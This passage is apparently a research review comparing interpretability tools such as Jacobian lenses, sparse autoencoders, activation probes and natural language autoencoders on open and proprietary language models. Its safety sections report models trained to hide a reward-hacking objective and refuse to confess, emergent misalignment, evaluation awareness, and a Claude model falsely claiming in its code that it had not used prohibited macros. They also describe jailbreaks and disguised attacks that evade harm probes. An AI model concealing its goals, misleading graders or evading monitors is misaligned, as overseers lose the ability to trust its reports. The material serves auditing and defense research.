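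Routine processing should not need the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

The workspace also seems to be a small part of the model. The researchers define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding up a few J-lens directions, typically no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations. To test whether this part is special, they split their vectors for various concepts into a piece inside the J-space and a piece outside it. They then asked the model to think of, say, a sport, and used each piece to swap its choice for another. The new choice was among the model's five most likely answers in 59%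 of trials with the inside piece, compared with 5% with the outside piece and 88% with the J-lens directions themselves.

The researchers used the same kind of swap to test two-step reasoning on 50 factual questions similar to the spider one. It produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token over a wide range of layers, accuracy on these questions dropped to near zero, but performance on simple classification tasks barely dropped.

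Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is incomplete. It can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output in roughly the first third of the model is mostly noise. They locate the workspace between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude.

### Nanda's replication on Qwen

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda reports a replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen3.6 27B. Nanda leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic asked him to review the paper and gave him an advance draft. The three researchers fitted the lens with 25 short prompts instead of 1,000 because Anthropic's tests had shown that even ten worked almost as well.

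| Experiment | Claude | Nanda's result on Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the item the model reports thinking of | Strong effect | Weak but positive effect |
| Thinking of a concept on request | Worked, more often in larger models | Moderate success |
| Distinct workspace layers | One clear middle block | Two or three overlapping bands |
| Concepts shared across languages | Found and changed by swaps | Replicated |
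| Recognising typos | Found | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | 54 to 70% of swaps worked | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Planning rhymes | Swaps changed the rhyme and earlier words | Failed |
| Steps in arithmetic | Appeared in the expected order | Failed |

Nanda also counts a test of word associations as a success despite its poor scores. Each question had only one accepted answer, and relevant words often ranked high in the examples he looked at.

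The two-step result could occur even if Qwen never used the middle step. Suppose the question is about the capital of the country that makes champagne, so the middle step is France. If Qwen's direction for France already resembles its direction for Paris, swapping France for China may push the model straight towards Beijing. In that case, swapping Paris for Beijing should work at least as well, and in Nanda's test it did.

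Gurnee and colleagues had checked for this in Claude and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that Claude does use the concept as a step. Nanda thinks his questions may have been too easy, with too many pairs like France and Paris, so his result doesn't show that Qwen reasons differently.

The failures on rhymes and arithmetic are also hard to interpret. In Claude, swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" also changed an earlier word, turning "coming fight" into "morning light". For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. Nanda suggests that Qwen might be too weak for these tasks, or that his team might have made a mistake.

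The tests on Qwen and Claude also differed. Nanda's team wrote new datasets to suit Qwen's abilities and scored swaps by how much the new answer's probability rose, whereas the Claude figures count how often it became the top answer. His list of experiments also leaves out two central parts of the workspace claim: using one concept for many kinds of question, and leaving routine processing unaffected. He still considers the core claims replicated and finds the evidence for some kind of working memory convincing.

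The replication also found that Qwen's J-lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences, which Anthropic hadn't reported in Claude. Steering against these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise puns and poems in six hand-picked prompts. A single Chinese token can hold a whole phrase, so Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar representations that the J-lens can't show. He describes the finding as preliminary.

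### A closer repeat of the Claude tests

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, followed the original procedure more closely on the same Qwen model. They used 1,000 prompts, Anthropic's fitting code and eleven groups of intervention experiments. One group tests whether the model can use a single concept to answer many kinds of question, a test that Nanda's list left out.

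As in Claude's spider example, the lens could find a concept the prompt didn't mention. On the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", it found "Italy" in an activation 39 layers before the end of Qwen. At that distance, the lens's top word matched the model's final output only 2% of the time, so a lens can be bad at predicting the output and still reveal an intermediate concept. But finding "Italy" doesn't show that Qwen uses it to reach the answer, so this example doesn't settle Nanda's question about France and Paris.

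Wang and Reid used Qwen mainly as a baseline for looped models, which run the same layers several times. They found a workspace in both looped models they tested, Ouro and Huginn, but had to adapt the lens because it couldn't follow concepts through all the loops. In 97 trials, Huginn never named a concept that the researchers had injected, although altering a concept it had computed itself changed its answer 98% of the time.

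They also show how much can depend on the choice of measurement. Two of their findings disappeared when they replaced a list of the top eight words with a more careful way of identifying active concepts. One ablation had an effect when they removed ten directions but not when they removed one.

### Lenses for other open models

Fitting a J-lens takes little compute compared with training a dictionary or an NLA. Nanda's team fitted one to Qwen3.5 397B in about an hour with four prompts and eight H200 GPUs, although they only checked it lightly. By July 2026, Neuronpedia offered the lens for 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen families, and files for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Lin and Chanin found it easy to steer the smaller models too hard, and had to apply swaps to fewer layers.

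Researchers have already begun to modify the method. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the readout to concepts that need more than one token. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) examines why an average of derivatives should give a good readout. If activations followed a normal distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the best linear predictor of the final vector, by a standard result in statistics. Real activations aren't normally distributed, and the paper works out how much this and the model's nonlinearity make the average Jacobian differ from that predictor.

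Every model needs its own lens, but some later studies take their settings from Claude. *U-Space* (2026) reads all of its models two-thirds of the way through their layers, based on Gurnee and colleagues' observations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) converts Claude's workspace range of 38 to 92% of depth into layers 24 to 58 of another model. Choosing the layers in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever give the best result. It also assumes that the workspace sits at the same depth in both models. The overlapping bands that Nanda found in Qwen are a reason to check this assumption for each new model.

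## Do these methods help with safety tasks on both open and proprietary models?

Some of these methods help on both. Linear probes detect harmful requests well in Gemma, and Google now runs more elaborate probes on Gemini in production. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have rarely beaten simpler methods on either kind of model, although they are good at exposing flaws in a dataset. Results on auditing (searching a model for hidden goals or behaviours) are harder to compare because the tests on Claude and on open models used different tools and criteria for success.

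### Features as classifiers in Claude

One way to detect when a user is asking for help with a biological weapon is to train a classifier on the model's activations as it reads the prompt. The classifier is usually a linear probe on the raw activations. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether SAE features would work better in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). They used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained the SAEs on extra biology text so that they would learn more precise biology features.

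A prompt has many tokens, but the classifier takes a single list of numbers. The researchers used either each feature's activation at the last token or its highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which is called max-pooling. If a "pathogen" feature had activations of 0, 4 and 1 on a prompt's three tokens, the last-token method would give 1 and max-pooling would give 4.

With max-pooling, features did about as well as raw activations on synthetic prompts, or slightly better. On a dataset labelled "human", raw activations did slightly better in Claude. Features had their clearest advantage when Bricken and colleagues translated prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded them in base64, which writes data as letters, digits and symbols. On these prompts, the AUC (the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one) was 0.96 for features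 and 0.90 for raw activations. The researchers don't specify which of the two models produced these figures, and they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

The researchers also used the features to find a flaw in the training data. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" was active on instructions about academic formatting, which happened to appear mostly in harmless prompts. The researchers added three such instructions, one at a time, to 300 harmful prompts, and both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. They also looked for similar weaknesses using the raw activations, but the phrases they found, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", rarely fooled either classifier.

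A classifier trained only on the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct did about as well as the others. The researchers suggest this is because shrinkage leaves a trace of every feature in that part. A good score for the features therefore doesn't show that the dictionary has cleanly separated out the dangerous concepts.

### Google DeepMind's negative results on Gemma

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a probe that combines only a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the probe's training data.

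The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and made others harmless by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and task changes that were not in the training data.

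An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The dictionaries were partly responsible. Google DeepMind had trained Gemma Scope's chat dictionaries on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without real conversations. Fine-tuning them on chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the original dictionary's reconstructions of the activations. It scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the real activations on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the dictionary had discarded information that mattered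 mainly on unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues can't tell whether better training would fix this. Harmful intent may be a simple combination of a few concepts, some of which the dictionary missed or distorted. If it isn't such a combination, even a perfect dictionary would give a poor small probe.

As in the Anthropic study, features helped clean the data. A feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two datasets, because only Alpaca contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

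### Can the two tests be compared?

The Anthropic and Gemma results are only loosely comparable. The Anthropic classifiers looked for one topic, using dictionaries trained on extra text about it, while the Gemma probes looked for harmful intent of any kind. The Anthropic classifiers could use the whole dictionary, but the Gemma probes used at most 50 features. "Unfamiliar" inputs were mainly new languages and encodings in one test and new jailbreaks in the other. The linear probe on Gemma was also already nearly perfect, so the SAE probes could hardly improve on it.

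Smith and colleagues consider their results fairly consistent with Anthropic's. They found little benefit from max-pooling and suspect that Gemma had already gathered the relevant information at the token that ends the user's turn. In the bioweapon prompts, that information may have been more spread out across tokens. The two studies therefore give little reason to think SAEs work better on Claude than on Gemma. Comparing the models properly would require the same prompts, similar dictionaries and the same kinds of classifier on both.

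Other studies have found that simple methods are hard to beat. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on a wide range of datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, SAE probes rarely beat other probes, and did so mostly when many labels were wrong and possibly when there was little data. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find flaws in datasets without using SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

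The Google DeepMind team cut back its basic research on SAEs after its own disappointing results and similar ones elsewhere on steering and removing knowledge from models. It continued some work on them and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. Smith and colleagues still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour, but thought the field had probably invested too much in them. They were more optimistic about linear probes, which they expected to be useful for monitoring frontier models with little compute.

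### From Gemma to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published by Kramár, Engels and colleagues in January 2026, describes such monitoring. Four of the researchers had also worked on the Gemma study. They use probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because many legitimate security questions resemble attacks. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself.

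The main problem was long prompts. A simple linear probe gives each token a score and averages the scores:

score = (w · x_1 + w · x_2 + … + w · x_n) / n

Here x_j is the activation at token j, w is the probe's direction, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 5, while ordinary code scores −1 per token. The request averages 5 by itself, but if it sits in a 900,000-token prompt of ordinary code, about the average length in the long-prompt tests, the average score drops to almost −1 and the probe misses the request.

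Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this, but a long prompt gives the probe many more chances to make a mistake. One such design raised a false alarm on 82% of long, ordinary prompts. The probe that the team selected for further tests averages the scores within windows of ten tokens, using learned weights that favour the more relevant tokens, and then takes the highest average. A single odd token therefore has less effect, and a harmful request still stands out.

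Kramár and colleagues compared this probe with earlier designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier. The attention probe in the table also learns which tokens matter, but averages over the whole prompt.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Disguised attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
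| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. The selected probe can therefore score well even though it misses over 40% of the attacks that another Gemini model disguised inside stories.

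The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the Gemini classifier. In the best arrangement, the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini. This arrangement had a lower error than Gemini alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed on Gemini. The basic method had carried over from open models, but the Gemma study couldn't have revealed the problem with long prompts because Smith and colleagues had avoided very long jailbreaks to keep their experiments fast.

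### Searching a Claude model for a hidden objective

Probes work when the developer already knows what to look for, but investigators in an audit usually don't. To compare auditing methods, researchers use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw.

The best-known example is the variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a secret goal, which Anthropic had also studied with attribution graphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training that gave it this goal. The first used documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the automated scorers used in training), such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. The second taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor has to find the goal that causes the odd behaviours as well as the behaviours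 themselves.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave the model to four teams who didn't know what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the objective, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only query the model and failed. Since the successful teams had access to both the internals and the data, the experiment doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed on their own. The interpretability tools in these earlier experiments worked by helping auditors trace the behaviour back to the training data, according to Anthropic's summary of the NLA paper, but a real flaw may have no such obvious source.

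### Automated audits of the same model

Later in 2025, Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which it describes in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils 'auditing agents' to test for AI misalignment* reports that the investigator agent found the root cause in 10 to 13% of runs. Combining the findings of several runs raised this to 42%. Another agent, which held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

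The usefulness of SAEs depended on their training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. They worry that an SAE may mainly be a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

For their own test in 2026, they trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on generic text. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the root cause in 12 to 15% of runs when it had the NLA but no access to the training data, according to Anthropic's summary. Without the NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

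In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations. Some of the descriptions linked the behaviour to "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected this behaviour to the others.

This is better evidence for NLAs than a plausible description of a single prompt, because the researchers knew the right answer. However, some of their choices helped the NLA find it. They made the NLA from a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fictional study. Real auditors could do the same with their own model. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer to read. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used in the other Claude experiments, mentioned individual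 biases but not the connection to reward models.

The 12 to 15% can't be compared directly with the 10 to 13% from 2025, because the auditor, its software and the scoring all changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the earlier grading rules undervalued evidence from a model's internals, so they added a rule to credit it. They then checked the grader against 22 reports that two of them had scored by hand.

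The NLA didn't help the agent find significantly more of the odd behaviours. It also gave no benefit when the agent could search only the pretraining text. In that case, the agent usually searched for "reward model" and found the documents about the Oxford study almost at once.

Without such a search, an auditor has to decide which of the NLA's claims to believe. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the NLA's claims about a text's general topic were correct about 64% of the time, but only 24% of its specific quotes and numbers were correct.

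### Did the same tools help on Llama?

Most outsiders can't repeat the Claude audits. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a much larger set of 56 target models based on Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, loyalty to a particular country or opposition to AI regulation. The team also released versions based on Qwen3.

For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Before the training not to confess, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' blog post. The stronger method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

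The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which didn't read activations. In that tool, a second language model wrote many different opening passages, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools, which had the target write users' messages or continue an answer from a given opening, reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

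The SAE tool used Goodfire's public dictionary for layer 50. It ran the target on 50 generic prompts, listed the most active features at each token, and discarded lists without a common theme. Overall, it helped little on any type of target, which matches the result for the generic SAE on the Claude model. In one case, however, it listed features for AI governance and regulation, which led the agent to discover a model's opposition to AI regulation. The agent had never found that behaviour by chat alone in the corresponding set of models.

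Activation oracles were among the better internal tools. Like NLAs, they use a language model to put activations into words, but they answer questions about an activation instead of writing an open-ended description. In document-trained models with the milder training against confession, they beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On opposition to AI regulation, their success rate was 88%, compared with 0% for chat. The five internal tools averaged 46.9% success on this type of model, compared with 40.2% for chat. The gain mostly disappeared in conversation-trained models. With the stronger training against confession, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the agent perform worse.

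Overall, steering a model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The steered models sometimes appeared to have flaws they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

A tool could also produce useful evidence without improving the audit. When the researchers checked the tools' output directly, some tools reliably pointed to the hidden behaviour. But agents often used a tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation, and other agents saw the relevant evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion.

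The AuditBench results also suggest some caution about the NLA's success on Claude. The flawed Haiku had learned about reward-model biases from documents, and on Llama, interpretability tools helped most with document-trained models. An NLA might do worse on a model that had learned its objective only from examples.

Outsiders could test this with Anthropic's open NLA for Llama 3.3 70B, the model used to make the AuditBench targets. However, this NLA also reads a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the Claude experiment showed that an NLA at that depth can miss the root cause.

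### Misalignment after narrow training

In the auditing experiments, researchers implanted the flaw on purpose. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a broad flaw can also result from narrow training. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, it sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

OpenAI studied the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used an SAE to find features that became more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning. Of these, a feature they called "toxic persona" had the strongest effect on misalignment. Increasing it made the original model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Its activity also helped predict which models were misaligned.

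In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5 14B without using an SAE. They computed a single direction by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Removing that direction greatly reduced misaligned behaviour in the fine-tuned model it came from, and also reduced it in versions of Qwen that they had fine-tuned on different data.

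Both studies found a direction in the activations that can control much of this behaviour, one in a proprietary model and the other in an open model. They don't show that the two directions represent the same thing. The OpenAI feature has examples of text that activates it, including quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggested the idea of a persona. The open model's direction is a difference between two averages, so it has no such examples and may combine several concepts.

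For this task, the SAE's main advantage was that it suggested an explanation. The Qwen study shows that researchers can find a direction that controls the behaviour without training a dictionary, if they already have examples of good and bad answers.

### Interpretability in audits before release

Anthropic has used several of these methods to examine Claude models before releasing them. In its 2025 assessment of Claude 4, Anthropic used its red-teaming agent, which found behaviours described in the system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model). By May 2026, Anthropic had also used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

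The most convincing case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to Russian in the NLA's descriptions well before the model switched to it, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This made them suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They searched the data and found such examples.

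In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were already active on the original problem.

Other findings are harder to confirm. During training, Mythos Preview used macros in a task that prohibited them and added a line to its code claiming it hadn't. The NLA described this as an attempt to mislead the grader. That is a reasonable interpretation of the code, but nobody can directly check what the model represented about its grader.

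The same problem applies to evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. Anthropic's summary reports signs of this in the NLA descriptions for 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and for less than 1% of the real Claude.ai conversations examined. The figure was 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

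To check the measure, the researchers steered Opus towards or away from recognising a test, and separately rewrote prompts to make them more realistic. The NLA readings generally changed as expected. The researchers counted a conversation as aware if even one of 50 sampled tokens had a matching description, so the percentages depend on that choice. In a blackmail test, the NLA readings showed less awareness than the model had expressed in its own text.

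NLAs also take a lot of compute to run, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use them on every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts of a long conversation to examine. The Gemini probes, by contrast, can process prompts of up to a million tokens.

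## What could explain a difference between an open and a proprietary model?

Keeping weights private doesn't change what a model computes. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's circuits would stay the same. So when researchers find something in Claude that they can't find in Llama, the cause must be something that tends to accompany secrecy, not secrecy itself.

Proprietary models are usually larger than open ones, and many have had more post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Both would make the models themselves different. Proprietary developers can also train larger dictionaries than most outsiders can, and they choose which results to publish, so even two identical models could look different.

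Open models also differ from one another. Gemma 3 27B uses the line break to carry a rhyme, and Llama 3.1 70B doesn't. Someone who compared Haiku only with Llama might therefore think openness explains a difference that also exists between two open models.

### Size, architecture and post-training

Size is the explanation with the best evidence. Within the Qwen3 family, for example, planning ahead for "an accountant" became reliable only at 14 billion parameters. But size didn't predict which models carried a rhyme at the line break. Size also affects interpretability tools. OpenAI found that larger models were harder to reconstruct, so a feature may be missing from a large model's dictionary only because the dictionary is worse.

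Architecture is harder to assess because developers of proprietary models rarely disclose it. A mixture-of-experts design could matter. In this design, each layer has many small MLPs, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The open models gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek R1 both use it. A transcoder for such a layer has to approximate a computation that switches between MLPs from token to token, so its errors may not be comparable with those of a transcoder for a layer with a single MLP. Outsiders don't know whether Haiku uses a mixture of experts.

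Post-training changes some of the internal activity that researchers study. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Replacing the chat model's activations at one layer with the base model's changed its predictions more than three times as much in the first nine tokens measured as over the whole reply. Of the features found only in the chat model, 40% were mostly active on the special tokens that mark whose turn it is to speak. Researchers who use a base model, or leave out the chat format, could easily miss these features and then report that the open model lacks something Claude has.

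### Dictionaries and their training text

Suppose a concept appears once in every million tokens. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest Claude dictionary would probably have a feature for it, and a 16,000-feature Gemma dictionary almost certainly wouldn't. A researcher would find the concept in Claude and miss it in Gemma even if both models represented it the same way.

The text used to train an SAE also matters, as the audits of the Haiku model with a secret goal showed. Seonglae Cho and colleagues argue that outside text can differ from what a model normally processes. They report that SAEs trained on text the model wrote itself are more consistent across training runs.

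### Prompts and selective reporting

Anthropic's published attribution graphs are successes from a method that gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. Suppose the method also succeeds on a quarter of prompts for some open model, and that success on one model is independent of success on the other. An outsider who repeats published prompts on the open model would then fail three times out of four, even if the models did not differ. In practice, the method probably tends to succeed on the same prompts in both models, so the failure rate should be lower, but it won't be zero.

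For example, if Gemma 2 2B planned in half of its poems, as Haiku seemed to, a test on the carrot couplet alone would still have an even chance of finding no planning. A test on ten couplets would be much more informative, because at that rate the chance of finding no planning in any of them is about one in a thousand.

Researchers also have to choose easier prompts for small models, and an easier prompt may not need the mechanism in question. Nanda raised this concern about his own two-step questions on Qwen. Researchers also select which features to present. In its study of how GPT-2 handles years, Goodfire hand-picked features with particularly clear or interesting interpretations from those that mattered in its graph.

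That study also shows that different methods can produce different accounts of a mechanism in the same model. Transcoder features looked narrower than the neurons described in earlier work on the same model and task. A difference in method may also explain the dispute over whether models add numbers using helixes or lookup tables.

### Do two dictionaries for the same model agree?

An SAE starts training from random numbers, and a setting called the seed determines which ones. If SAEs uncover the features a model really uses, the seed shouldn't matter much.

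Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order but different seeds. Since features come in no particular order, they used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

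Only 42% of the features passed. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% passed. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for identifying the text that activated it. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer, often foreign words. A researcher with only the second SAE might have concluded that Pythia has no feature for these citations.

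In earlier work, SAE features appeared more consistent across seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its SAE training as robust across two seeds, and other work on GPT-2 found over 90% of features in common. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier SAEs were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK. In their tests, overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features.

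Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 TopK SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table shows their results for three designs at similar sparsity, along with well-known dictionaries of each type.

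| SAE design | Stable features | Unstable features | Variance explained | Also used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| JumpReLU | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% | Gemma Scope |
| TopK | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% | GPT-4, Qwen-Scope |

These figures look better than the 42% for Pythia partly because the matching rule was looser. It compared only decoder directions and allowed several features to share a partner. The ranking still complicates comparisons between models, because the best-known dictionaries for Claude, Gemma and GPT-4 each used a different design. If the ranking holds for larger models, some of these dictionaries are more repeatable than others for reasons unrelated to the models.

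Removing the unstable features hurt GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their being active less often. The unstable features were also more likely to respond to surface patterns such as capital letters or parts of words.

As a group, the unstable features in different SAEs covered much the same region of the activation space, so they weren't just noise. One possible explanation is that each SAE described that region with a different set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every SAE, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

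Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In another test, the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random. Hardly any features were stable, yet automatically written descriptions of them could still score well. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything, let alone that two models have learned the same thing.

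### A floor for comparisons between models

Two dictionaries for the same model can disagree, which limits what a comparison of two models can show. Suppose that two dictionaries for Claude agreed on 40% of their features, and that a Claude dictionary and a Gemma dictionary agreed on 35%. Then 65% of the Claude features would have no match in the Gemma dictionary, but 60% would have no match in a second Claude dictionary either. At most the remaining five percentage points could reflect a difference between the models, and even those might come from a difference in dictionary size.

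The baseline has to use the same matching rule as the comparison. Researchers can't calculate the cosine similarity between a direction in Claude and one in Gemma, so they would have to match features another way, such as by their activity on the same text. They would then have to match the two Claude dictionaries that way too. Outsiders can measure this baseline for Gemma but not for Claude.

Reusing a seed can cause the opposite error. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope was trained with the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this explains why another group found such good matches between the features of neighbouring layers.

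This problem affects some methods less than others. A direction computed as the difference between two averages and a Jacobian lens both use no random starting point, although both depend on the choice of text. Findings from these methods should be easier to compare across models than a list of SAE features.

### Crosscoders and false differences

One way around the matching problem is to train a single dictionary on both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed this at Anthropic in a note they described as preliminary. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 cover several layers of one model, but the same design can cover two models, A and B. Both models read the same text, and the encoder turns their activations into one list of feature activations f_1, f_2 and so on. Each model then has its own decoder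 directions:

x̂_A = b_A + f_1 d_1^A + f_2 d_2^A + …

x̂_B = b_B + f_1 d_1^B + f_2 d_2^B + …

A feature looks shared if its directions are long in both models. If its direction in A has shrunk to nearly zero length, the feature appears to exist only in B.

An early open replication by Connor Kissane and colleagues, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder Paper*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Minder and colleagues trained a larger crosscoder on the same pair, with 73,728 features, and it appeared to contain 3,176 that only the chat model had. They then found that most of these were false, and traced the problem to the L1 penalty used in training:

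λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

The penalty can create false differences in two ways. The first is a severe form of the shrinkage seen in ordinary SAEs. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1, its direction in the base model has length 0.1, and λ is 0.4. Setting that direction to zero adds 0.01 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.04, so training removes the direction. The base model still represents the concept, only more weakly, but the crosscoder shows it as exclusive to the chat model.

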